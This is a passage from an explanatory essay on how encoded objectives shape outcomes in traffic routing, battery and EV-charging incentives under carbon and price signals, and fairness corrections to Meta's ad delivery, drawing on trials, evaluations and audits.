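The second row matters more because it includes the roads that received extra traffic, and it shows that the trial did more than move congestion to other roads. But Arora and Kreidieh report results by road, so their figures don't measure how the diverted drivers fared.

The carbon saving is less certain. Arora and Kreidieh estimate a potential saving of thousands of tonnes per city per year. SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), gives about 1,000 tonnes a year, roughly what 200 vehicles emit. Either amount is small for cities with so many cars.

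Faster roads may also attract more traffic, an effect that transport planners call induced demand. Alexandre Bayen, who worked on the trial, told SFGate that if such a scheme is too successful, "more people will start driving" and cancel the gains, so the team aimed for improvements too small for people to notice. Alternating the advice from day to day would also have hidden most of this effect, since people had no lasting improvement to respond to.

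### Would drivers accept a slower route?

An app that gives users slower routes to benefit the network may lose those users. In the best traffic pattern for Braess's example, 3,500 drivers spend 67.5 minutes on the road while a 45-minute route is open. A rival app could attract any of them by offering that route, but if enough drivers took it, every trip would take 80 minutes again.

There is no direct evidence on whether drivers abandon an app for this reason, but there is some on whether they follow route advice. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) notes that real drivers often deviate from routes designed for the network, and uses data on their responses to choose recommendations they are likely to accept. *Virtual Immersive Reality based Analysis of Behavioral Responses* (2019) cites a 2006 finding that drivers comply more readily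 when they can see what they gain. A route that helps the network instead leaves the driver visibly worse off and benefits other people.

The sacrifice may not have to be large, however. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central planner that gives some weight to the common good. They found that a moderate weight was enough for significant savings. The Register (2016) reported that the model cut congestion by up to 30%. Google's trial achieved far less, but it changed few trips and used only alternatives that took about as long.

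So the objection is strong against long detours but weak when two routes are nearly equal. Google's trial shows that changing which of two nearly equal routes a planner recommends can bring some benefit, although it doesn't show how drivers would react if they knew. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the city authorities.

### Whose purpose a route serves

Drivers usually want to arrive soon, residents want quiet streets, and the city wants traffic to flow. Cutting carbon may require fewer trips. No single formula for weighting road segments can serve all of these purposes. The operator of a self-driving fleet would have more power than an app to balance them, because the operator chooses the routes itself.

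Gilbert thinks people work out what they want from roads partly by using them, and proposes measures for such fleets as a starting point for public deliberation.

| Concern | What the measure counts |
|---|---|
| Access to food | Homes from which people would choose a shop with good food |
| Pollution | People near the exhaust, with closer people counting for more |
| Carbon dioxide | Length of all trips, including those people make only because travel has become easier |
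| Street markets | Shops that a pedestrian manages to visit |
| Road wear | Discomfort and delay over the long run, including repairs |
| Local business | Visits that customers find worth the travel time |

The pollution measure divides each person's weight by the square of their distance from the exhaust, so one person 10 metres away counts as much as 100 people at 100 metres. A planner that minimised the total would avoid crowded streets, but a detour around them could burn more fuel and score worse on the carbon measure.

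The carbon measure assumes that people make a trip if it is worth more to them than the fare plus the value of their time. Suppose a trip is worth $9 to someone, takes 24 minutes and has a $3 fare. If she values her time at $20 an hour, the total cost is $11 and she stays at home. If she can work in a self-driving car, an hour of travel might cost her only $10, so the total falls to $7 and she goes. A fleet that cut the emissions of each trip by 2% but led people to make 5% more trips of the same length would raise total emissions by about 3%. Google's estimate for fuel-efficient routing, which adds up savings trip by trip, would not include this increase.

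For food, the measure gives a home full marks if the good shop takes only slightly longer to reach than the nearest bad one. Suppose people will accept five extra minutes, the bad shop is 5 minutes away and the good one is 15. The fleet can get full marks by cutting the trip to the good shop to 10 minutes, or by lengthening the trip to the bad shop to 10. Gilbert recognises this loophole and the objection that such a system would be paternalistic, but argues that a crude measure is better than ignoring the effect.

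That is reasonable if people use the measure to monitor a fleet. Having the fleet optimise the measure, as Gilbert also intends, is riskier because the planner will search for the second solution as readily as the first. Road wear presents a similar problem, because a planner that always picks the smoothest road for the next trip spreads the damage evenly, so all the roads need repair at the same time.

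Gilbert's measures are simple models that still need testing against real fleets, and someone would have to decide how much weight each one gets. Sending more passengers past one shopping street, for example, takes trade from another. Gilbert argues that if the public does not decide such trade-offs together, they will be arbitrary or a company will make them privately. Google already made such a choice in its ten cities when it selected which roads to relieve, and therefore which roads would take the extra cars.

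## Using prices and carbon signals to direct batteries and chargers

Google could relieve a busy road by changing a number in its map, because drivers were already following its advice. A grid operator rarely has that much influence over the batteries and car chargers in people's homes, so it mostly has to direct them through prices.

### How a grid sets local prices

The calculation that grid operators use to select the cheapest power stations is called economic dispatch. Suppose a coal plant beside a small town can generate up to 400 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant beside a city can generate up to 200 at $60. The town uses 50 megawatts, the city uses 250, and the line between them can carry 150. If *c* is the coal plant's output and *g* is the gas plant's, the operator has to

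minimise 20*c* + 60*g*, subject to *c* + *g* = 300 and *c* − 50 ≤ 150

The last condition is that the power the town doesn't use, which flows to the city, can't exceed the line's limit. The answer is 200 megawatts of coal and 100 of gas, which costs $10,000 an hour. With a bigger line, coal could supply everything for $6,000 an hour.

The calculation also gives a price for each place, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. The price is $20 in the town and $60 in the city, because the line is full and only the gas plant can supply more to the city. At night the city uses only 120 megawatts, so the line has room and the price is $20 in both places. A battery owner in the city can profit by charging at night and discharging by day. This also lowers the cost of running the grid, and the operator doesn't need to know that the battery exists.

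### What the price leaves out

This works well if the goal is cheap electricity. But suppose the coal plant releases 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and the gas plant 0.4, and neither plant pays for its emissions. The battery takes in 10 kilowatt-hours at night for 20 cents. It loses 15% of the energy and returns 8.5 kilowatt-hours by day, worth 51 cents. The owner earns 31 cents. But the extra coal power releases 10 kilograms and the battery displaces only 3.4 kilograms from gas, so emissions rise by 6.6 kilograms.

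A charge of $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide would cut the owner's profit to about 18 cents, but it would be too low to change anyone's behavior, so emissions would stay the same. The profit would disappear at about $47 a tonne. At about $67, coal would become the more expensive fuel and the order in which the two plants run would change.

A price can also encode a sensible goal and still fail because power plants cannot respond to it. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas froze power stations and much of the equipment that supplied them with gas. The state's regulator ordered the wholesale price set at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times the usual level, and it stayed there for about four days. A price that high should bring every available plant into service, but the frozen plants could not start, and the grid operator had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand.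 Texas later addressed this problem directly by requiring power stations to prepare for cold weather.

### Ten cars on one transformer

Few households pay the local wholesale price. Some have a time-of-use tariff, which makes electricity cheaper during fixed hours. If the cheap period starts at 10 pm, a car owner can set an app to begin charging then. The supplier's goal of reducing evening demand becomes a start time in the charger.

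But the neighbours' chargers have the same start time. In one Canadian trial, a typical car charging at home drew about 7 kilowatts and took about 22 kilowatt-hours on days when it charged. If ten such cars share a transformer and all start at 10 pm, they draw 70 kilowatts for about three hours. Spreading the same charging evenly over the eight hours until 6 am would reduce the load to about 28 kilowatts.

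Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran that trial, reported in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, with an Alberta electricity distributor. In July 2023, they randomly divided 202 electric cars into three groups. Owners in the time-of-use group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 pm and 6 am or between 10 am and 2 pm, which cut their price by about 19%. Those in the managed group earned the same reward at any hour but let software choose when to charge, as long as the car was ready by the departure time they had set. The control group received no reward.

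Few of these cars shared a real transformer, so the researchers assigned them to imaginary ones, with about ten cars on each. Each day they drew a random capacity between 12 and 24 kilowatts for each transformer, subtracted typical household use, and recorded how far charging exceeded what was left.

| Result | Time-of-use reward | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours | Down 70% | Down 66% |
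| Overload in off-peak hours | Up 133% | No significant change |
| Highest demand on a transformer, compared with the control group | 24% higher | 17% lower |

The tariff moved charging out of the evening, as its designers wanted for the grid as a whole, but it also created a new and larger peak on the local wires, which the encoded goal had left out. Bailey and colleagues point out that hourly prices would probably make this worse by concentrating charging in even fewer cheap hours. Prices that differed from house to house could solve the problem in principle, but households tend to prefer predictable bills, and the Texas storm made regulators warier of exposing them to unpredictable ones.

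Managed charging staggers the cars' start times, much as Germany staggered the trip points of its solar panels. Owners overrode the software in fewer than 1% of 5,743 managed sessions, but 20 of the 70 managed cars left the trial, compared with nine in the time-of-use group. Nine of the 20 had lost their connection after a password problem with Tesla's system, so it is hard to say how many owners disliked giving up control.

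All of these owners had volunteered for a charging trial, so they may not represent owners in general. *If you build it, they may not come* (Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, 2026) reports a test of managed charging across all electric cars in a California utility's territory. Few owners enrolled, even for high payments, and the researchers could rule out even a modest effect on electricity use across all the cars. Managed charging seems the better engineering solution, but it cannot protect a transformer if most of the cars connected to it are not enrolled.

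Drivers' responses can also depend on how the goal is presented. *Electric Vehicle Charging at the Workplace* (Garg, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment to move charging into sunny hours, with 629 participants on a university campus. Neither payments nor information about climate benefits changed how much people charged, but the two shifted the timing in opposite directions.

### California's efficiency standard for batteries

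California has the longest public record of a regulator trying to make customers' batteries cut carbon. The state's Self-Generation Incentive Program (SGIP) has subsidised equipment in homes and businesses since 2001, at first to reduce peak demand. A 2009 law shifted its focus to greenhouse gases. By the end of 2024, SGIP covered almost 52,000 batteries, according to Verdant Associates' *2024 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2026).

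The law limited subsidies to equipment that the regulator determined would reduce emissions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Self-Generation Incentive Program Greenhouse Gas Staff Proposal* (2018) explains that the regulator encoded this requirement in 2012 as a standard for round-trip efficiency, the share of the electricity put into a battery that comes out again. A later version required batteries to average at least 66.5% over ten years. The regulator implicitly assumed that electricity tariffs would reward owners for charging when the grid was clean and discharging when it was dirty.

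The timing of a battery's use matters more than its efficiency, although efficiency is easy to measure and wasted electricity does cause emissions. Each row below shows a battery that takes in 10 kilowatt-hours, with grid emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

| Efficiency | Grid emissions when charging | Grid emissions when discharging | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
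| 85% | 0.40 | 0.42 | Adds 0.43 kg |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.42 | Adds 0.01 kg |
| 85% | 0.20 | 0.45 | Saves 1.83 kg |
| 66.5% | 0.20 | 0.45 | Saves 0.99 kg |

In the first row, charging causes 4.00 kilograms of emissions, and the 8.5 kilowatt-hours the battery returns avoid only 3.57 kilograms. Even an excellent battery cannot cut emissions on that schedule, while one that barely meets the standard saves almost a kilogram on a better schedule. At 85% efficiency, a battery cuts emissions only if the grid emits at least 18% more per kilowatt-hour when the battery discharges than when it charges.

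### Why the batteries raised emissions

The assumption about tariffs was false. Utility Dive reported that the non-residential batteries studied in 2016 added 726 tonnes of carbon dioxide. E3 (2018), a consultancy that worked on the evaluations, found another net increase in 2017. The batteries raised emissions on average regardless of their efficiency, so a stricter efficiency standard would not have solved the problem.

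This was largely because of how businesses pay for electricity. Besides paying for the energy they use, many pay a demand charge based on their highest demand at any moment in the month. Suppose a shop's demand peaks at 100 kilowatts at 11 am and the charge is $20 per kilowatt. A battery that supplies 20 of those kilowatts saves the owner $400 that month. But California often has plenty of solar power at 11 am, so using the battery then prevents few carbon emissions. If it recharges in the early evening, when gas plants have taken over from solar, emissions rise.

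The owner has done nothing wrong, and the battery may have helped the shop's local wires. The demand charge rewards customers for limiting their own peak, whenever it occurs. Time-of-use tariffs did not correct for emissions because their expensive hours did not match the hours of high emissions, and for many businesses, lowering the demand charge saved more money anyway. Alex Morris, who worked on policy for the storage industry, told Utility Dive, "We had no idea retail rates were such a poor price signal."

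By other measures the programme was working. The California Public Utilities Commission's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* reports in its foreword that the batteries reduced demand at peak hours and probably lowered customers' bills. An evaluator who looked only at bills, peak demand and efficiency would have seen no reason to change the rules.

### A carbon signal every five minutes

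In 2018, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission proposed a signal based directly on emissions. A contractor would publish the marginal emissions rate for northern and southern California every five minutes, along with forecasts for the next 72 hours so that software could plan ahead. The contractor was WattTime, a non-profit that estimates grid emissions.

Nobody can directly observe which power station would supply the next kilowatt-hour, so the method infers it from the local price. It assumes that a gas plant sets the price and works out how much gas that plant must be burning for the price to cover its costs:

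emissions rate = *k* × (electricity price − operating cost) / (gas price + *k* × carbon price)

Here *k* is the carbon dioxide released by burning gas, about 0.053 tonnes per million British thermal units (MMBtu). If electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, other operating costs are $3 per megawatt-hour, gas costs $4 per MMBtu and carbon costs $30 a tonne, the plant must be burning about 8.4 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour, which releases about 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

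The formula also needs limits, because a price can rise for reasons unrelated to fuel. At the Texas price of $9,000, the formula would give an emissions rate of 85 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly 200 times that of a gas plant. In practice the signal is capped at the rate for the least efficient plant. The rate is zero when operators are switching off solar power that the grid can't use.

The staff proposed tying 60% of each business's subsidy to its battery's effect on emissions. Businesses would receive this share over five years, and each annual payment would fall by a quarter if the battery saved less than 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of its capacity. A business would lose half the payment if its battery raised emissions, and all of it if the increase exceeded 25 kilograms. New home batteries would have to charge mostly from the owner's solar panels, and their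 owners would have to choose a tariff with a peak period starting at 4 pm or later.

In August 2019, the commission adopted new rules that took effect for the 2020 programme year. They required the public signal, set enforcement standards for emissions and gave older and newer batteries different ways to comply.

### What happened to emissions

The annual evaluations divide each year's change in emissions by the batteries' capacity. In the table, a minus sign means emissions fell.

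| Year | Home batteries, kg per kWh of capacity | Business batteries, kg per kWh of capacity | All batteries, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −3.6 | +16 | Increase |
| 2019 | −8.1 | +3.9 | +559 |
| 2020 | −10.7 | Increase | Decrease |
| 2021 | Decrease | −2.6 | −6,930 |
| 2022 | −16 | −3.5 | About −13,000 |
| 2023 | −17.3 | −5.1 | −19,094 |
| 2024 | −18.8 | −9.6 | −28,433 |

The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from the California Public Utilities Commission's evaluation for 2019. Those for 2020 come from Utility Dive, which reports an average cut of 2.3 kilograms across the whole programme. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Verdant Associates' *2021-2022 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2024), and those for 2023 come from the Commission's evaluation for that year. The most recent figures come from Verdant Associates' July 2026 evaluation.

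The direction is clear, but the exact numbers are less certain. Later evaluations lowered the estimated saving from home batteries in 2019 from 8.1 kilograms to 4.3. In February 2022, WattTime released a new version of the signal, whose assumptions raised its values in most hours. Evaluators use the same signal to calculate the batteries' emissions, so part of any change between years may come from the method. The total has also grown because the programme kept adding batteries.

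Even in 2024, the average business battery saved less than half of the 25 kilograms that the staff had proposed requiring for full payment.

### How much the signal contributed

Business batteries made their largest gain in 2019, when their added emissions fell from 16 kilograms to 3.9. This was before the new rules took effect, so the gain can't be credited to the carbon signal.

In homes, what matters most is when the battery charges. Verdant Associates compared three groups in 2024.

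| Home battery | Change in emissions, kg per kWh of capacity |
|---|---|
| Paired with solar panels and charging from them | −22 |
| Paired with solar panels but charging overnight | +5 |
| No solar panels | +7 |

The batteries that charged overnight discharged in the same expensive evening hours as many of the others, so the difference comes mainly from when they charged. Panels alone do not make the stored electricity clean, because the owner could otherwise have used that solar power or sent it to the grid, where it would displace another plant. Charging from solar helps because it happens in the middle of the day, when the displaced plant would have emitted little or nothing. A battery without panels could achieve the same by charging from the grid at noon.

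The emissions added by batteries without solar panels rose from almost 4 kilograms in 2022 to 5 in 2023 and 7 in 2024, even though a carbon signal that should have led them to cut emissions was available throughout. Verdant Associates still recommends finding ways to get these batteries to follow a carbon signal or real-time prices. Enforcement has also been light for home batteries. More than 34,000 of the newer ones are not covered by emissions reporting for each developer (the company responsible for a group of projects) until their fifth year.

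A federal tax credit may have had more influence on how home batteries charge. For years, homeowners who claimed it for a battery had to charge the battery from solar panels, and the California Public Utilities Commission found that home batteries paired with solar panels took 99.8% of their charge from solar in 2019. A change in federal law later removed this requirement. The share of paired home batteries that charged overnight rose from 3% in 2023 to 6% in 2024. The timing is consistent with the change in law causing the increase, although Verdant Associates also points to cheap overnight tariffs for electric cars.

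Those tariffs give owners a strong reason to switch. Among batteries that shifted power into the expensive evening hours, those charged overnight saved their owners $33 a year per kilowatt-hour of capacity, compared with $21 for those charged from solar. Dividing the extra $12 by the difference in emissions, about 27 kilograms, gives roughly $440 per tonne of carbon dioxide, more than ten times California's carbon price in 2024. The comparison is rough because the emissions figure covers all solar-charging home batteries, including those that mainly supplied the household. But it suggests why a signal without a financial incentive would have little effect on these owners.

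The change in business batteries is harder to explain. Those without solar panels went from adding 1 kilogram in 2022 to saving 3 in 2023 and 6 in 2024, so on-site solar charging cannot be the reason. Many of the newer ones discharge for longer during the evening peak, and batteries at car-charging stations recharge in the morning. The tariffs reward this behaviour, but the carbon rules may also have contributed. The evaluations cannot separate the two effects because nobody randomly withheld the signal from some owners.

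Solar charging, helped by tariffs with peak prices from 4 pm to 9 pm, probably accounted for most of the emissions reductions in homes. The signal itself probably contributed little there, and its effect among businesses is unknown. The 2019 rules may still have been worthwhile, because they led the programme to measure emissions and enforce requirements on them.

### Emissions the batteries could still avoid

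Emissions are highest during only part of a five-hour peak-price period, so the price is a crude guide to them. Most home batteries can discharge at full power for two or three hours, so one that starts at 4 pm is empty by 7 pm, when the grid is often at its dirtiest. Waiting until 7 pm would save the owner almost as much money and avoid more carbon.

Verdant Associates simulated the best possible schedules for the same batteries, assuming perfect knowledge of future demand and solar output. Scheduling home batteries to minimise emissions saved 92 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of capacity, about three times what the modelled batteries actually saved. Minimising the utilities' costs saved nearly as much. Minimising customers' bills saved only 31 to 35 kilograms, which was still more than the actual schedules saved.

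Current tariffs steer batteries in roughly the right direction, but a price that tracked the grid's hourly costs would achieve far more. Owners would save less, though, because the carbon-saving and cost-saving schedules both cut home bills by less than the batteries' actual behaviour did. Somebody would have to pay owners the difference or persuade them to accept it.

Many owners want their batteries for other purposes. About 62% of the solar-paired home batteries mostly supplied the household with its own solar power, regardless of the time of day. Another 13% sat nearly idle, often fully charged in case of a power cut. The programme's rules don't allow this, but it is understandable where utilities shut off power to prevent wildfires.

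Battery owners respond when they are paid for a specific action. Batteries enrolled in an emergency scheme normally discharged about 5% of their capacity in the hour from 6 pm, but they discharged 21% on days when the scheme was activated. These owners had chosen to join, so others might respond less, but the result suggests that the problem is the incentives rather than the equipment.

### Average and marginal emissions

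California used a marginal rate to measure how a battery changes emissions. Many companies and public websites use an average rate, which divides all the grid's emissions in an hour by all the electricity it supplies in that hour. The two rates can lead to opposite actions.

Suppose a data centre has a computing job that needs 1,000 kilowatt-hours and can run at night or at midday.

| | Night | Midday |
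|---|---|---|
| Supply | 80% nuclear and hydro, 20% gas | 70% solar, 30% gas |
| Average rate, kg per kWh | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| What supplies extra demand | Gas | Solar power that would otherwise go to waste |
| Marginal rate, kg per kWh | 0.40 | 0 |

Running the data centre's job at night makes a gas plant burn more fuel and adds 400 kilograms of emissions, while running it at midday adds nothing. By the average rate, night wrongly looks better, at 80 kilograms against 120 at midday. The night average includes nuclear and hydro plants that would have produced the same amount without the job, and the midday average includes gas plants that keep running because they could not restart in time for the evening. An advertiser makes a similar mistake by counting every sale that follows an ad instead of the sales the ad caused.

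Average rates are better for dividing responsibility for emissions, because the shares add up to the grid's total. If the grid supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours in that night hour, it emits 80 tonnes, and customers who use the average rate will report 80 tonnes between them. If they all used the marginal rate, they would report 400 tonnes.

### Which rate should guide data centres?

Carbon-aware computing means moving flexible work to times or places with cleaner electricity. In 2020 Google described a system that did this for tasks such as processing videos, using next-day forecasts of the grid's average emissions rate. As data centres have grown, which rate to use has become a practical dispute.

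In *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025), Philipp Wiesner and Odej Kao argue against using marginal rates. Nobody can observe a marginal rate, they say, so users have to trust a model they cannot check. A rate of zero also doesn't show how much spare power there is. If 50 megawatts of solar power are unused and data centres move 200 megawatts of work into that hour, fossil-fuel plants may have to supply the other 150. Wiesner and Kao would prefer grid operators to publish the amount of excess power.

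These are serious objections to relying blindly on the marginal signal, and the California formula, which infers emissions from a price, illustrates them. But they do not make the average rate a good substitute. In the example above, the average rate reflects the grid's mix exactly, yet following it would mean choosing the dirtier hour. Publishing the amount of spare power would improve a marginal signal by showing how far a data centre can rely on it.

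The same disagreement appears in how companies account for their emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for reporting emissions, held a consultation from October 2025 to January 2026 on how companies should count the electricity they buy. Under its proposal, a company could claim clean power only if a plant generated it in the same hour the company used it and in a region that could deliver it. Google adopted hourly matching as a goal in 2020. Amazon and Meta belong to the Emissions First Partnership, which wants companies to get credit for the emissions their purchases avoid, calculated with marginal rates.

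Each side has found a weakness in the other's method. A company that matches its use hour by hour may sign a contract with an old hydroelectric plant that would have run anyway, which lowers its reported emissions but not the grid's. Counting avoided emissions would direct money to places where a new solar farm displaces coal, but the credit depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the purchase, and companies benefit from a generous one. It seems best to keep separate accounts of the electricity a company uses and the emissions its decisions change. The Protocol has been considering a separate method for the second.

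A data centre that draws 500 megawatts day and night for 20 years affects which power plants companies build and which old ones they keep open, so hourly average and marginal emissions rates are not enough for deciding where to build it. This evening's marginal rate reflects only how existing plants respond to a little more demand. If utilities respond to the data centre with new wind and solar farms, today's marginal rate overstates the harm, and if they respond with new gas plants, a midday rate of zero badly understates it.

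## Adding fairness and fraud limits to ad delivery

An ad auction sets a separate price for each viewer, much as a grid operator's dispatch calculation sets a price for each location. A viewer's price depends on how much other advertisers will pay to reach that person. An ad open to everyone can therefore appear mostly to the group that is cheaper to reach, even if the advertiser wanted an even mix.

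### Why an ad for everyone can miss women

Suppose an employer opens a job ad to men and women alike, and the platform's software buys as many views as the budget allows. Other advertisers compete harder for women, so fewer of their views are cheap. On a given day, these views are for sale:

| Price per view | Views by men | Views by women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5¢ | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 1¢ | 4,000 | 4,000 |
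| 2¢ | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The software buys the cheapest views first. A budget of $30 pays for the 6,000 views at half a cent, 67% of them by men. With $110, the software can also buy every view at one cent, and the men's share falls to 57%. The employer reaches men and women equally only by spending $230 and buying every view.

Nobody in this example decided to favour men. The encoded goal is to get the most views for the money, and it doesn't specify who the viewers should be. If the employer required equal numbers of views from men and women, $30 would buy about 2,667 views from each group, or 5,333 in total, 11% fewer than before.

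Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this effect in a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ad was meant to be neutral between men and women, but fewer women than men saw it. Young women are a prized audience, so an algorithm that optimized for cost-effective delivery showed the ad to more men. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, women aged 25 to 34 are especially expensive to reach. The delivery software could produce this result without predicting women's interest in science.

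### How small differences in predicted interest grow

Predictions can skew delivery too, because the auction multiplies an advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that the viewer will respond. Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click on an ad for flats, and the platform predicts that 1% of one group will click and 0.8% of another. Ignoring the quality score, the ad is worth 2 cents in auctions for the first group and 1.6 cents in auctions for the second. If the strongest rival ad is worth 1.8 cents everywhere, the landlord's ad wins every auction for the first group and none for the second.

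In practice rival bids vary, so the split is less extreme, but the auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees the ad. The predictions may even be correct. That is a reasonable defence for running shoes, since showing ads to the people most likely to want them saves money and spares everyone else. The defence is much weaker for housing, jobs and credit, where US law prohibits discriminatory advertising. In the landlord's case, the eight in every thousand people in the second group who would have clicked on the ad never learn that the flats exist.

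### Separating the platform's choices from the advertiser's

Early concern about discrimination focused on advertisers. In 2016 ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later agreed to remove age, gender and some location targeting from housing, job and credit ads. The change restricted how advertisers could target ads, but not how Facebook distributed an ad within the audience they chose.

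In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the platform's role in deciding who sees an ad by buying hundreds of ads. They spent more than $8,500, and the ads received millions of views. They gave ads the same target audience and changed one thing at a time, such as the budget or the picture, so targeting could not explain why different people saw the ads.

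| What the ads were for, or what changed | Who saw them |
|---|---|
| Same ad, different budgets | Over 55% men at very low budgets; under 45% at high ones |
| Bodybuilding | Over 80% men in some cases |
| Cosmetics | Over 90% women in some cases |
| Lumber jobs | 90% men and 72% white in the most extreme case |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women in the most extreme case |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black in the most extreme case |

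The first row matches the price mechanism, in which a larger budget buys more of the expensive views. The results in the other rows come from the ads' content. An ad with text aimed at men but a picture aimed at women went mainly to women, at the same rate as an ad with both text and picture aimed at women.

To test whether Facebook started with an even mix and adjusted it as people reacted, Ali and colleagues made their pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the image data was still in the file. Delivery still differed significantly between the stereotypically male and female pictures. Viewers could not have been reacting to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

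Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it to advertisers. Auditors solved this by building audiences from public voter records that list race. If an audience contains only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others, auditors can infer viewers' race from the platform's report on where people saw the ad.

These results come from particular ads, and the job figures are the extremes, so they do not measure the average skew of job ads on Facebook. They also date from before the US government required Meta to change its delivery system. But they show that an ad can reach a lopsided audience even when the advertiser chooses a neutral one.

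### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time. Meta also had to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and build a system to correct skewed delivery of housing ads. Meta (2023) announced this system as the Variance Reduction System, or VRS.

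VRS compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ads that people in the target audience saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men account for 40% of the ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Moving a tenth of all views from women to men would remove it. Meta uses the sex people state in their profiles. For race, it uses each person's surname and postcode to estimate the probability that they belong to a group, then compares Black, Hispanic, white and other users.

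Under the settlement, Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on targets for the share of housing ads that must stay below a given variance in each four-month period.

| Maximum variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

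An ad can exclude a small group entirely and still have a variance of only 10%. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% but receive none of an ad's views, while white users receive 10 percentage points more than their share. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so the ad meets the looser limit although no Black user saw it. Measuring what fraction of its expected share each group received would reveal the exclusion.

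The comparison also depends on the audience the advertiser selected. If a landlord uploads a list of past customers who are nearly all white, delivering the ad in the same racial proportions produces no variance. Meta had planned to start excluding some customer lists from housing, job and finance campaigns in March 2025, but it announced in *Version 22.0*, a set of notes for developers, that it would not go ahead.

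### How VRS changes a bid

As an ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the variance, and a machine learning model sets a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex, and predicts which adjustment will bring the shares closer together.

In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid by 1.2 for the second group would raise the ad's value from 1.6 to 1.92 cents, enough to beat the rival's 1.8. But the landlord would then pay 1.8 cents for a view with a 0.8% chance of a click, or $2.25 per expected click, compared with $1.80 for the first group. VRS can also reduce the variance by lowering bids for the first group, but then the ad loses some auctions it would have won and the second group gains nothing.

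The settlement covers only housing ads. Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads, as ProPublica reported, and later planned to include other financial products. Advertisers must declare when an ad belongs to one of these categories, and Meta also checks for undeclared ads.

### Did more people see the ads?

Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova tested VRS from outside Meta for *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched VRS on, and once without the label. Advertisers risk a ban if they leave the label off a real housing ad, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and finance. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with an audience of 30,000 people drawn evenly from Black and white men and women in North Carolina's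 voter records.

Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs. The results without VRS also update the earlier audits. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests, so an ad's content could still strongly affect the race of its viewers. The variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests, which suggests a smaller problem for these ads.

VRS reduced the variance by race to below 10% in all 18 tests and to below 5% in 15 of them. But it cut the average number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. The hair product ad is an example of how views were lost. Without VRS, it went disproportionately to Black users and women. With VRS, both of the groups being compared saw less of the ad in four of its six tests. In a fifth, one group lost many views and the other did not gain as many.

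So in these tests VRS met its target largely by making delivery to the favoured group worse, which researchers call levelling down. The settlement allows this because it limits differences between shares but sets no minimum for the number of people reached. The shares are of impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance.

The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues examined how much this could matter using 32,867 political ads from 2024, whose spending they took as a guide to other ads. The largest 19% received 79% of all views. A platform could therefore meet the 81% target for race by correcting only its smaller ads, leaving about four fifths of views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a possibility under the settlement, not as something they found Meta doing.

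The reductions in variance are less certain than the changes in reach and cost. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads with VRS. This assumes that VRS moves delivery towards the eligible ratios, which is part of what they were testing. The reach and cost figures don't rely on that assumption, though they come from small, one-day campaigns.

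VRS had much less effect on job and credit ads, which Meta had included voluntarily. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black, compared with 43% to 44% under the housing label and 60% to 65% without VRS. This is only one ad, shown to a few audiences, but the difference suggests that Meta applied looser limits where no court had set any.

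### Splitting the budget instead

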